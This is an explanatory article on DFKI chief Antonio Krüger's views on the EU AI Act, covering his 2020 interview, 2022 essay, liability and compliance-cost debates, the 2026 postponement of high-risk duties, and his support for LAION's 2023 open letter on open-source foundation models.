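# Antonio Krüger on the EU AI Act and the regulation of foundation models

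## Who is Antonio Krüger, and what does the EU AI Act regulate?

Antonio Krüger (born 1967) is a German computer scientist who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). He has commented on European AI law since 2020, before a draft of the AI Act existed. The act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024 and sets rules for AI systems according to the harm their use could do. Krüger's comments concern what such a law should control, how strict it should be, and whether Europe can use it to set a standard for others.

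### Career

DFKI's supervisory board made Krüger chief executive on 7 November 2019 (Karger, 2019, *Change in DFKI Management*). His predecessor, Jana Koehler, stepped down by agreement with the board and took over a research department. Krüger came from inside DFKI. According to DFKI's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), he directed its Innovative Retail Laboratory from 2009 to 2018 and has been professor of computer science at Saarland University in Saarbrücken since 2009. Before that he taught geoinformatics in Münster. He also co-founded Eyeled, a Saarbrücken company that develops mobile information systems.

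Krüger's field is human-machine interaction, the study of how people operate computers and understand what computers do. He leads DFKI and also runs its department for cognitive assistants. In Diplomatisches Magazin's *The AI companion*, he described the department's work as building an AI companion that supports people in many situations of their lives.

Krüger, who is not a lawyer, had worked on AI policy before his first interview on European rules. He was one of the 19 experts on the commission of inquiry on AI that the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, set up in September 2018, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Professor Antonio Krüger is appointed to the “Artificial Intelligence” Inquiry Commission* (2018). Such a commission brings together members of parliament and outside specialists to study a subject and recommend policy, but it does not write laws. This one dealt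 with social responsibility and the economic, social and ecological potential of AI. His official DFKI profile, *Antonio Krüger*, also lists him among the 96 experts involved in the International AI Safety Report of 2026.

### What DFKI is, and who pays for it

DFKI is a non-profit limited company founded in 1988. Its *Company Profile* describes it as a public-private partnership that turns basic research into product functions, prototypes and patentable solutions. It has 29 research departments, more than 560 projects, and sites in cities including Saarbrücken, Kaiserslautern, Bremen and Berlin. About 960 researchers and administrators work there, along with 600 graduate students.

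DFKI receives no institutional base funding, the fixed yearly grant on which many public research institutes rely, and has to win its money project by project, according to its entry in Germany's public register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). The public grants listed there for 2025 add up to about €71 million. The federal research ministry gave the most, some €25.5 million, followed by the economics ministry with €9.1 million and the European Commission with €8.6 million. Six German states together gave just under €18 million. DFKI's total output that year was €93.8 million, according to its *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*. If the two figures cover the same projects, public money pays for roughly three quarters of the work. Most of the rest comes from business with industrial partners. Donations are small, and nearly all of the 2025 total was a gift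 of between €330,001 and €340,000 from the chipmaker Intel for basic research.

The register entry names Krüger as one of seven people who represent DFKI's interests to parliament and government. In 2025, DFKI spent between €10,001 and €20,000 on this work, which took up a tenth of one full-time post. As of June 2026, the work was not aimed at any particular law.

DFKI's ownership is harder to see than its funding. According to its accounts, the company has subscribed capital of €2.08 million, of which it held €364,000 itself at the end of 2025. One shareholder is Sartorius, a supplier to the life-science industry, whose head of corporate research, Oscar-Werner Reif, has chaired the supervisory board since November 2025, as DFKI (2025) announced. The rest of the board gives an idea of who backs the institute, although a seat does not imply a shareholding. DFKI lists 38 members, including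 delegates from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel, SAP, BMW, Volkswagen, Bosch, Airbus and Deutsche Telekom. The federal research ministry, several state ministries and four universities also have seats.

These organisations have different interests in the AI Act. Google and Microsoft develop large AI models. Carmakers and engineering firms build AI into products, some of which will fall under the strict part of the Act. The ministries belong to governments that negotiated the Act and now have to apply it. The head of such an institute would probably want continued research funding and freedom for industrial partners to use the results. He would be unlikely to oppose regulation outright, because governments that helped pass the law pay for much of the institute's work. This is an inference from DFKI's structure and does not show that any funder shaped what Krüger said.

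A more direct interest arose in November 2025, when DFKI, with Krüger as its named representative, joined SOOFI, a consortium formed to build an open language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *Rückenwind für die KI-Entwicklung in Deutschland und Europa* (2025), the announcement by KI Bundesverband, the industry association that leads the project, puts the funding from the economics ministry at €20 million up to the end of July 2026. One stated aim was compliance with the AI Act. DFKI thus became a co-developer of the kind of model that European governments had argued over in late 2023. Because the project began two years after that argument, it is more relevant to Krüger's current statements than to those he made at the time.

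### How the AI Act works

A law like the AI Act starts as a proposal drafted by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The draft goes to the EU's two legislative bodies, the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. Each settles its own position. Negotiators for both then meet with the Commission to agree on a common text, a stage called the trilogue, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result.

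The AI Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to law, according to the dates in *AI Act of the European Union*, a guide by Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, and the Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023. The trilogue ended in agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament and Council gave their final approval in March and May 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. The German government could use its seat in the Council to press for different rules on foundation models in the last weeks of the talks.

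The Act takes a risk-based approach, so the strictness of its rules depends much more on the harm a use of AI could do than on the technique behind it. For example, the law treats image recognition that sorts holiday photographs very differently from image recognition that guides a surgical robot, even though the two may work in much the same way. The Act sorts uses of AI into four risk classes. Most of the examples below come from *European Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary for businesses by the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK).

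| Risk class | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, which rates people's behaviour using data from unrelated parts of their lives | A ban |
| High | Software that evaluates job applicants' CVs | Strict duties before and after the system reaches the market |
| Low | A chatbot | A duty of transparency: users must know that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | A spam filter | No additional duties |

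An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that other EU laws already regulate, such as a medical device. Or it may serve one of the sensitive purposes the Act lists, which include running critical infrastructure, marking examinations, selecting staff, assessing creditworthiness, and certain tasks in policing, border control and the courts.

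The heaviest duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 of the Act, a firm that sells software for ranking CVs, for example, must run a risk management process for as long as the product is in service. This process must look for foreseeable harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as a ranking that disadvantages women or older applicants. The firm's training data must be representative and largely free of errors. It must write technical documentation before the first sale, build in automatic logging, and give customers instructions that explain how the system works. A person must be able to supervise the software in use and stop it. The firm must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain a quality management system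 that covers all these duties.

Before launch, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. Providers of CV software can do the check themselves. Some biometric systems need a state-authorised outside inspection body, and for a product such as a medical device, the body that already inspects the product also examines the AI. The provider of a stand-alone system then enters it in an EU database, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. If the system changes fundamentally, the provider must repeat the process. The high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed that date.

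The Act does not cover systems that exist solely for research and development. The Act's duties therefore mostly begin to matter for an institute like DFKI when it or a partner takes a result to market.

### Why foundation models fit badly

A foundation model is trained on broad data, and others can adapt it to many uses. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are the best-known kind. Foundation models are hard to classify under the AI Act because its risk classes depend on use, and the developer has not settled on a single use. A software company may build the model into a tool for ranking CVs, which is high-risk. A shop may use the same model for a customer chatbot, and someone else may use it to filter spam.

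Legislators who want to keep the four classes then have two obvious options. They can judge a model by its most dangerous possible use, but that would make nearly every foundation model high-risk, including those used only to sort e-mail. Or they can wait until someone puts the model to a high-risk use and place the duties on them. The software house in the example would then have to vouch for training data that it did not choose and may never have seen.

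Legal scholars took up the problem within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, observed that regulators in the EU and elsewhere had focused on conventional AI models rather than large generative ones. *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), an essay in Internet Policy Review, went further and judged the Act's risk-based approach too limited for ChatGPT and similar systems. The Commission had written its proposal a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, which helps explain the gap. The final Act closes it, at least formally, with separate rules for "general-purpose AI models".

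### What Krüger has said, and where

The record of Krüger's views on AI law is short, and only part of it is publicly available. The earliest item is an interview from 10 November 2020, five months before the Commission's proposal. The full interview is available in Meinungsbarometer.info's *Europa will Künstliche Intelligenzen stärker regulieren* (2021), which documents an online debate whose organisers asked politicians, researchers and foundation staff the same four questions. Krüger's essay *Transparente KI als Erfolgsfaktor für die EU* (2022) is also available in full. He wrote it in June 2022, while the proposal was pending, for a special publication that accompanied a business conference on AI. These two texts are the best evidence of his views because they give his reasons as well as his conclusions. Both predate ChatGPT, and neither discusses foundation models.

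The later items offer less detail. On 23 August 2022 the news service Table.Media published Visser's *Antonio Krüger* (2022), an interview with a headline in which Krüger warns against regulation that stifles innovation. Readers without an account can see the headline and a short introduction, but none of Krüger's answers. A comment from April 2023 came a few months after ChatGPT's release and shortly before the Parliament adopted its position. Broadcast appearances followed, including a March 2025 interview with BR24, the news service of Bavaria's public broadcaster. According to a notice by Saarland University (2025), when asked whether AI is killing our future, Krüger said no and pointed to the economic value it could create in Europe.

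## Which uses of AI does Krüger want the law to control?

Krüger wants strict rules for AI where a mistake could seriously harm someone, and few or none elsewhere. He said this in a November 2020 interview, one of seven that Meinungsbarometer.info collected. The questions covered ethical standards, liability, an AI register or inspection body, and Europe's chances against American and Chinese companies. Comparing his answers with the other six makes it easy to see where he differed.

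### Dignity, explanation and appeal

Krüger began with human-centred AI, which he presented as an alternative to how the US and China run the technology. He said that the dignity of the individual must come first, and that the German constitution and the EU's values must hold when AI is in use. He saw no need for further ethical requirements, because these values already imply a good deal. Jason Chumtong, an AI specialist at the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation, similarly argued that equal treatment of job applicants is an old standard, and that the task is to enforce it when software sorts them.

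Regina Ammicht Quinn, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, argued that nearly everyone agrees fairness is good, but the agreement ends when a development team has to test an algorithm or question its training data. For example, hiring software could aim to select the same share of men and women, or to make equally few mistakes about each group. These goals can conflict, and an appeal to dignity does not settle which should take priority. Someone has to turn fairness into a requirement that a company can meet and an inspector can check.

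Krüger said that systems that decide autonomously must be able to explain their decisions, and that people must be able to trace errors as they can with an aircraft's flight recorder. He wanted ordinary citizens as well as experts to be able to understand an automated decision and object to it.

The flight recorder illustrates only part of that demand. It stores flight data and cockpit sound, which investigators use to work out the cause of a crash. Software that rejects a loan application can likewise log the applicant's data, the model version and the score, but the log alone would not show the applicant which facts counted against her.

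The AI Act requires logging so that errors can be traced, and it deals with remedies separately. In Lexaris' *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), an online edition of the Act, the section on remedies contains two rights for the people affected. Under Article 86 they can ask the organisation that used the system what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers most of the sensitive purposes on the Act's list, such as credit scoring, but not AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 85 anyone can complain to the supervisory authority about a breach of the Act, although a complaint does not overturn the decision.

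Part of what Krüger asked for in 2020, the right to contest a decision, was already law. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let people demand human review of fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects.

### A book tip and a medical device

The interviewer also asked about calls for an AI register or an "AI TÜV", named after the German inspection bodies best known for regular safety checks on cars. Krüger replied that he could partly understand the idea but did not know exactly what it meant. He said that self-driving cars would go through the TÜV anyway, and that medicine already had strict rules on when a product may reach patients. He saw no sense in putting every AI system through such a procedure. If an online shop recommends a book or a piece of music, he said, the likely harm is too small to justify it.

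The argument works well for his two examples but less well for the software that falls between them, which sorts job applicants, scores borrowers or assesses benefit claims. Such software can do serious harm, and no counterpart to the TÜV existed to inspect it. Krüger gave no example of this kind of software, which accounts for much of the AI Act's list of sensitive purposes.

Ammicht Quinn rejected a general inspection body for the same reason as Krüger, and Axel Voss, a Christian Democratic member of the European Parliament, did not want more administration. Alexandra Geese, a Green member, agreed that AI in a screw factory differs from AI in a personnel office, but she wanted a European authority that could inspect data and every stage of development. Carla Hustedt, who worked on the ethics of algorithms at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, called for a public register of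 all AI systems used by the state. She said that people often learned of such systems only years later and that Amsterdam and Helsinki already kept registers. Krüger's point about harmless shop recommendations does not address her concern, which was the state's use of AI.

The final Act treats the shop much as Krüger wished. SCL, a British society for technology law, says in *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) that recommender systems are minimal-risk and carry no obligations. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, is less clear. Its *Risk levels* puts personalised product suggestions among the applications without particular risks, but later lists recommendation algorithms under limited risk, with transparency duties. The first classification fits the Act better, because the Act's transparency article covers things like chatbots, synthetic content and emotion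 recognition.

A recommender can still do harm when it chooses news or videos for millions of people. The EU addresses this mainly through another law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services and submit to audits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, makes those duties the starting point for regulating AI built into such platforms. The rules still depend on how the AI is used, as Krüger wanted, but also on how many people it reaches.

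The Act treats AI-based medical devices much more strictly. The European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) gives AI-based medical software as an example of a high-risk system. It is high-risk because the Act's annex of product laws includes the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows. The strict duties apply only if an outside body must check the device, as is normally the case for software that looks for tumours in scans. A feature that only adds convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure could endanger someone.

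The high-risk duties for such products now start on 2 August 2028, but they may change for medical products before then. The European Union has told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that overlapping duties can be dropped. A separate reform of the device rules, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would go further. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to medical devices unless the Commission reinstated specific ones. The 2026 amendment made a similar change for machinery but not for devices, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the question to be debated mainly as part of the device reform.

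The European Parliament was due to vote on that reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent inspections could put patients at risk. It has an interest in the outcome because its members earn money from inspections. The reform would fit Krüger's remark that medicine already had strict rules of its own, though he was talking about an inspection body, five years before the proposal.

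The EU did create a limited register, its database of stand-alone high-risk systems. Public authorities must also register their use of most such systems, which gives Hustedt part of what she wanted. Providers must also register any system that serves a listed purpose but poses no significant risk. In 2026 the EU simplified this last duty but kept it, calling registration crucial for public accountability.

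### Who pays when AI causes harm?

Krüger thought existing liability law was broadly sufficient. He said that makers and operators of AI systems are already liable for what they do, and that some products have special rules. He allowed that individual fields such as medical technology might need adjustments.

Geese and Hustedt disagreed, for different reasons. Geese cited American software that estimated how likely offenders were to commit another crime. It disadvantaged Black people because its data reflected past discrimination. The software had processed the data correctly, so in her view it was not legally "defective" and its victims had no civil claim. She wanted operators of risky AI to pay for damage even when they were not at fault, as the keepers of cars do. Hustedt worried about systems that keep learning, whose effects are hard to foresee and whose workings are hard to follow.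 She argued that the public would bear the risk if the law stayed unclear.

Geese had identified a harm that product liability does not recognise. Hustedt described a different problem, which is that even when the law recognises a harm, the injured person may be unable to prove what went wrong inside the system. Making operators and producers responsible in principle does little to help either group of victims. Geese overstated her case somewhat, since anti-discrimination law can provide a claim where product liability does not. In Germany, a rejected job applicant can seek compensation under the General Equal Treatment Act, but she must first produce evidence that points to discrimination, which is difficult if she cannot see how the software ranked her.

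Voss, who had steered a report on AI liability through the European Parliament, took a position between the two camps. He agreed with Krüger that the existing framework had proved itself, but he saw a gap in it and wanted to close it by making the operators of high-risk systems liable regardless of fault.

The EU has since replaced its 1985 Product Liability Directive. The new directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, now expressly counts as a product. The manufacturer must pay for death, injury, damage to property or loss of private data that a defect causes, whether or not it was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it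 excessively difficult to prove.

This partly solves the problem Hustedt raised, but not the one Geese raised, because discrimination alone does not trigger liability under the directive. She and Voss had also wanted operators to be liable regardless of fault, which the directive does not require.

The Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It concerned claims against people or companies that had acted wrongly, and could have covered discrimination. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered the disclosure of information about high-risk systems and presumed a link between the fault and the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

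Krüger was partly right about what the EU would do. It passed no separate liability law for AI, but it found the old product rules inadequate and rewrote them for products well beyond medical technology.

### Would other countries follow Europe's rules?

In 2020, Krüger also argued that the EU need not give up just because the US and China seemed to be ahead, since it has a large market and the power to regulate it. He pointed to the GDPR, whose rules the big internet companies had largely adopted in places such as Africa and South America because one strict global standard is simpler and cheaper than a different solution for each market. He said European AI rules could likewise become a blueprint for the use of AI worldwide.

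The legal scholar Anu Bradford had named this mechanism the Brussels effect in 2012. It requires no agreement between governments, since companies spread the rules for their own convenience. Krüger gave no figures for how far data protection rules had spread this way. Two others in the debate admired the GDPR but had doubts about its results. Hustedt said that national authorities often lacked the means to enforce it, and Chumtong complained of websites that block visitors until they deal with a consent notice.

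For the AI Act, the main test has not yet taken place. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Interview Corina Apachite und Ruth Janal* explains that developers in the US and China must follow the Act when they serve the European market. This does not oblige them to follow it elsewhere. The duties for the listed high-risk uses start only on 2 December 2027, so no maker of recruitment software has yet had to decide whether to sell its European version in Brazil as well. The technical standards that would specify these duties are also late. Only one, on quality management, was available by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

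The cost argument probably holds better for some duties than for others. A company that has cleaned up its training data for Europe has little reason to train a second, worse model for everyone else, but it can easily confine a database entry or a notice to European customers. It can also withhold a model from Europe, a possibility Krüger did not mention. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, it used the licence to withhold the versions that can read images from developers based in the EU. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation, and its dispute was mainly over data protection, which Krüger had cited as a success.

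By April 2023, Krüger supported a call for a global AI summit from the members of the European Parliament in charge of the AI Act. He said in Table.Media's *DFKI CEO* (2023) that regulation "should not just happen at the EU level" and that the EU would have to bring in at least the US and possibly China.

The two positions are compatible, since Europe can write its own rules first and then use them as an opening bid in negotiations. A summary published with Visser's interview in August 2022 still described Krüger as seeing a pioneering role for Europe. But his emphasis shifted from 2020, when he thought Europe's market was enough to spread its rules abroad and treated the US and China as models to avoid, to 2023, when he thought Europe needed their cooperation. ChatGPT's release in between made the lead of American developers hard to overlook, which may explain the shift, but he gives no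 reason in the published comment, which is two sentences long.

DFKI returned to the subject in February 2025, when governments and companies met in Paris for an international AI summit. DFKI's *AI Action Summit* presents four of the institute's experts, Krüger, Andreas Dengel, Kristian Kersting and Philipp Slusallek. It is an institutional statement, so none of its arguments can be credited to Krüger alone. DFKI describes a European "third path" between largely unregulated innovation in the US and a centralised model in China.

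Some of it resembles what Krüger said in 2020. DFKI wants standardised tests and certificates for trustworthy AI, above all for safety-critical uses such as autonomous systems and medical diagnosis. This is compatible with his rejection of an inspection body for all AI, as long as the tests are limited to risky uses. DFKI also recommends "neuro-explicit" AI, which combines models that learn from data with explicit knowledge and logical rules, so that people can check how a system reached its decision.

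DFKI argues that this technique suits the AI Act because the Act demands transparency and explainability. This slightly overstates the case, since providers of high-risk systems must enable their customers to interpret the results but may use any technique that achieves this. DFKI also has a financial interest, since it could compete for European funding for such research.

The institute's larger aim is to make the principles of trustworthy AI a binding standard "at the European and global level". It does not explain how the standard would bind countries outside Europe, whether through the market, as Krüger expected in 2020, or through the agreement with other powers that he called for in 2023. At the summit, DFKI reports, American officials criticised AI regulation as a brake on innovation.

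## When does regulation become too much, in his view?

Krüger thinks regulation becomes too much when it leaves developers too little room to innovate, but he doesn't specify where that point lies in any of his available statements. He explained the idea most fully in his June 2022 essay in Handelsblatt Journal, a supplement by the conference organiser Euroforum and not part of the newspaper Handelsblatt.

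### Good news or a "reales Desaster"

Under the heading "Regulierung hilft, Überregulierung schadet" (regulation helps, overregulation harms), Krüger described the AI Act as a law that would require special certification procedures for high-risk applications. He called this really good news for Europe as long as it made developers more transparent and so protected users. He saw a problem only if the final law unduly narrowed the room innovation needs, which he said would be a "reales Desaster" (real disaster) for Europe's knowledge economy and its emerging AI ecosystem.

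Krüger did not name any duty in the draft that went too far, or say how much cost or delay a company should accept. His advice to legislators was also general. He asked them not to obstruct future inventions because of today's problems, and to give researchers clear goals and attractive competitions. A law that prescribed one method of explaining AI decisions, for example, could shut out a better method invented later. The Act largely avoids this by setting aims and leaving the technical detail to standards.

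Krüger's comparison of dictation software with a self-driving car also hints at where he might draw the line. Someone who dictates a message knows what she said, can spot mistakes on the screen and decides whether to send it. A passenger cannot check the car's decisions, because the car has to act before anyone could approve them. By this logic, strict rules matter most where users can neither judge the result nor veto it.

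Krüger did not propose this as a legal test, and it would not work well for recruitment software. A recruiter can overrule the software's ranking, but she will not notice a good applicant near the bottom unless she reads all the CVs.

In at least one field, Krüger wanted strict rules without mentioning innovation. He told Diplomatisches Magazin that it was right to regulate facial recognition in public spaces strongly, and that countries should outlaw AI in autonomous weapons. He also said the draft Act reflected many recommendations from the Commission's expert group on AI, in which DFKI had taken part. The interview is undated, but he said the European Parliament was "currently debating" the Act, so it predates the final vote in March 2024.

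Visser's interview with him for Table.Media, two months after the essay, had the same warning in its headline. She opened by asking him whether a regulation can cover a field as unexplored as AI. In her introduction, she writes that he still saw room for improvement in the Act, but she doesn't say where.

### Whose innovation?

Krüger does not single out startups and small companies in his available statements, although critics of the AI Act often speak up for them. The "knowledge economy" and "AI ecosystem" in his essay include universities and large companies as well as startups.

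In September 2025, Krüger and six co-authors wrote in *Cybernation Deutschland*, a white paper on a national AI infrastructure, that overregulation and poor working conditions must not hinder research and innovation (Binnig, Peters and colleagues, 2025). They did not say which rules they meant. Krüger's comments on Germany's small and medium-sized companies in DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026) were about their data, which could be used to train specialised AI models. The argument about regulation's effect on small firms therefore comes from other people, but it is the easiest version of his warning to test.

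### What compliance could cost

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's value.

The estimate is based on the 2021 draft and an average system, and it leaves out the cost of a new quality management system. The study the Commission ordered put that cost at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. A maker of medical devices already has such a system and can spread the cost over many products. A ten-person company that sells one program for ranking CVs may have to build one from scratch, and could pay more for it than the program is worth.

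Philipp Hacker, a law professor who co-wrote the 2023 paper on regulating ChatGPT, made a similar distinction at a press briefing in January 2024. According to the transcript, Science Media Center's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024), he thought large companies could cope with the costs, as could startups that build advanced foundation models, since developing them is so expensive anyway. He saw a considerable hurdle for small and medium-sized companies, especially those with high-risk products. Many of these products serve fields such as medicine and education, where he thought Europe urgently needed AI.

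Hacker also complained that the AI Act duplicated detailed rules already in place for medicine, banking and insurance, and did not fit them properly. He expected this to create needless bureaucracy that would harm innovation, but he still considered the Act better than no law at all. His complaint is more useful to a legislator than Krüger's general warning because it points to a remedy, which is to merge the overlapping duties while keeping the protection.

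At the same briefing, Björn Ommer, who leads a computer vision group at LMU Munich, worried about vague wording. He argued that large companies can afford lawyers to deal with it, while smaller ones may find the risk too great and stay out. He saw signs that the Act could harm European research and business but thought it too early to tell.

Interviews from autumn 2025 give some support to these concerns. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society. Most supported the Act's aims, but companies complained of redundant paperwork, unclear responsibilities and a disproportionate burden on smaller firms. Interviewees also described companies avoiding high-risk products, longer development times and sceptical investors, though compliance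 came up as a possible competitive advantage.

The researchers chose participants to cover a range of views, so the study can show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are. Participants described what they expected, because no high-risk duty applied yet. The study is also not fully independent of Hacker's earlier criticism, although Jana Costas was responsible for the interview findings. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. It also leads the language model project that DFKI joined that November.

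A related policy brief, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), mainly blames the overlap between EU laws and concludes that the AI Act itself is "not the main obstacle".

### Relief for research and small firms

The Act addresses part of this criticism. It exempts pure research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Commission's 2021 draft, still the official proposal when Krüger wrote his essay in 2022, had no general exemption for research, so his warning was more pressing for an institute like DFKI then than it would be now.

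Small firms may submit simplified technical documentation and pay lower fees for outside inspections. The smallest can also run a simpler quality management system, which reduces the largest item in the cost estimate. Fines for small firms also have a lower cap.

Member states must also provide regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new AI under a regulator's supervision. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing. A company unsure whether its software counts as high-risk can find out there before it spends money complying with the wrong rules, and the regulator learns how the technology works.

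How much this helps depends on the budget. Lajla Fetic of the non-profit appliedAI Institute for Europe assessed Germany's plans in a March 2026 statement for a Bundestag committee, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*. Fetic (2026) called for more money so that companies could test their systems in simulated or real conditions as well as get legal advice. Without that, she argued, they would have little incentive to take part.

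### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for the sensitive purposes on the Act's list from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for already regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

The main reason was that the technical standards were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise companies. Hacker and colleagues described both delays in November 2025, the month the Commission proposed its package of changes to EU digital law. Under the old timetable, a company would have had to design its documentation and tests before it could find out whether they met the standard.

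Some governments wanted more than a delay. In April 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he would push to exempt industrial AI where possible from a "regulatory straightjacket", according to GMA Network's *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*. Industrial AI was also one of the main disputes when negotiators postponed a trilogue round, Visser reported in *AI omnibus*. In the end the relief for machinery did not extend to all industrial products.

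Other parts of the Act went ahead. Bergt (2026), in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*, reported that more transparency duties would apply from 2 August 2026, along with penalties for violations. One of these duties requires providers to make AI-generated content recognisable to people and machines, for instance with a watermark.

The postponement supports a narrow version of Krüger's warning, since the EU had set deadlines before companies could know exactly how to meet them. No company has yet had to comply with the duties themselves, so it is still unclear whether they stifle innovation.

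### Who supervises companies in Germany?

A company's burden also depends on how many authorities it has to deal with, which Krüger's essay did not address. Germany should have named its authorities by 2 August 2025 but missed the deadline because its coalition government had collapsed in late 2024, according to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. A ministry draft followed in September 2025.

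As of March 2026, the government's bill made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator best known for telecoms and energy, the central coordinator. It left much of the supervision to BaFin (which supervises banks and insurers), the media authorities, the bodies that already inspect particular products, and authorities that the 16 federal states still had to choose. Fetic expected more than a hundred authorities to take part, while Spain and Poland had each named one.

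The arrangement benefits medical device makers, which can keep dealing with inspectors who know their products. It is harder on software companies that have never sold a regulated product and must first find the right office. Two authorities might also interpret the same duty differently. Fetic therefore wanted a single point of contact for companies, standard templates for smaller ones and a formal way to settle disagreements between authorities. In its position statement, DIHK, which represents the chambers of commerce, likewise supported the bill's aims but warned of fragmented responsibilities and missing contact points.

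### From rules to computing power

Since the Act became law, Krüger has spoken mainly about investment, data and computing power. In March 2025 he discussed AI's economic potential in an interview with the public broadcaster BR24. In a report by ZDF, another public broadcaster, he said that Germany could still catch up with the US but had little time, according to Saarland University (2025). In May 2025 he talked to a regional newspaper about what Europe lacks in the AI race. Saarland University announced that interview under the title "Eine europäische KI macht uns technologisch souverän" (a European AI makes us technologically sovereign).

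The white paper from September 2025 is the clearest evidence of a change. In it, Binnig and colleagues want Germany to develop its own foundation models so that it does not depend permanently on American and Chinese suppliers. They call for at least two "gigafactories", data centres that would each hold at least 100,000 specialised chips and cost €3 billion to €5 billion, by 2030. At least ten smaller centres would adapt and run the models, and a new German AI agency would manage the programme.

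They also address the argument that the GDPR and the AI Act protect Europe and give its companies an advantage. They reply that similar measures in other areas of IT had hardly any effect on the world market or on the success of Europe's own industry, and they conclude that law alone cannot deal with the risks of dependence.

Krüger was much more optimistic earlier. In 2020 he expected European rules to become a blueprint for the world. In 2022 he wrote that data protection had fulfilled many hopes, and that Europe's market would profit enormously if the EU achieved transparency in AI. These statements do not strictly contradict the white paper, since data protection can protect people without producing successful companies. But the commercial benefit of regulation predicted in the white paper is much smaller. The white paper is a joint text, so Krüger was willing to sign it but may not have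 written the passage himself.

He still thinks rules can help business. At GITEX Europe, a technology fair in Berlin, he called for more investment and argued that companies specialising in trustworthy AI would benefit from regulatory certainty and growing international demand, according to DFKI's *Prof Antonio Krüger at GITEX EUROPE*. When Deutsche Telekom opened a large AI data centre in Munich in February 2026, he said it made sense to have such alternatives within Europe's own legal framework, as DFKI's *New AI infrastructure for industrial value creation in Germany* reports. He told DW the same month that Germany would stay competitive if companies trusted the infrastructure enough to hand over their data.

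His emphasis has therefore shifted, partly because the occasions were different. The 2020 debate was about regulation, while the later events were about competitiveness or a new data centre, and by then the Act's text was settled. DFKI also stands to gain from public spending on AI models and computing power.

His requests to legislators have changed too. In 2022 he asked them to leave room for innovation. Three years later, he and his co-authors wanted new laws to cut the energy costs of AI data centres and speed up their construction. They also wanted a "pragmatic" approach to data protection and copyright so that developers could train models on European data.

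## What is known of his position in the 2023 dispute over foundation models?

Krüger is not known to have commented publicly on the dispute in November and December 2023, so there is no basis for putting him on either side. However, he had taken a position on foundation models half a year earlier by signing an open letter about the draft AI Act.

### The open letter of April 2023

The letter came from LAION, a German non-profit association that publishes open datasets and models for AI research. LAION's *A CALL TO PROTECT OPEN-SOURCE AI IN EUROPE* (2023) dates it to 28 April 2023, when the European Parliament was still settling its position on the Act. LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* lists Krüger as a supporter and gives his title at DFKI, but does not list DFKI itself.

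In its letter, LAION mainly objected to treating every foundation model as high-risk. It argued that this could make it impossible in Europe to develop open-source models, whose code, training data and trained parameters anyone can inspect and reuse. It called for requirements proportional to a model's actual risk and, where appropriate, for open-source models to be exempt from rules intended for closed services such as ChatGPT.

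Hahn reported in *Top researchers on the AI Act* that the supporters all accepted regulation in principle but wanted it to be proportionate. According to the letter, the risk of a system depends on its training data and computing power as well as its intended application. This goes further than Krüger's 2020 interview, in which he spoke only about uses.

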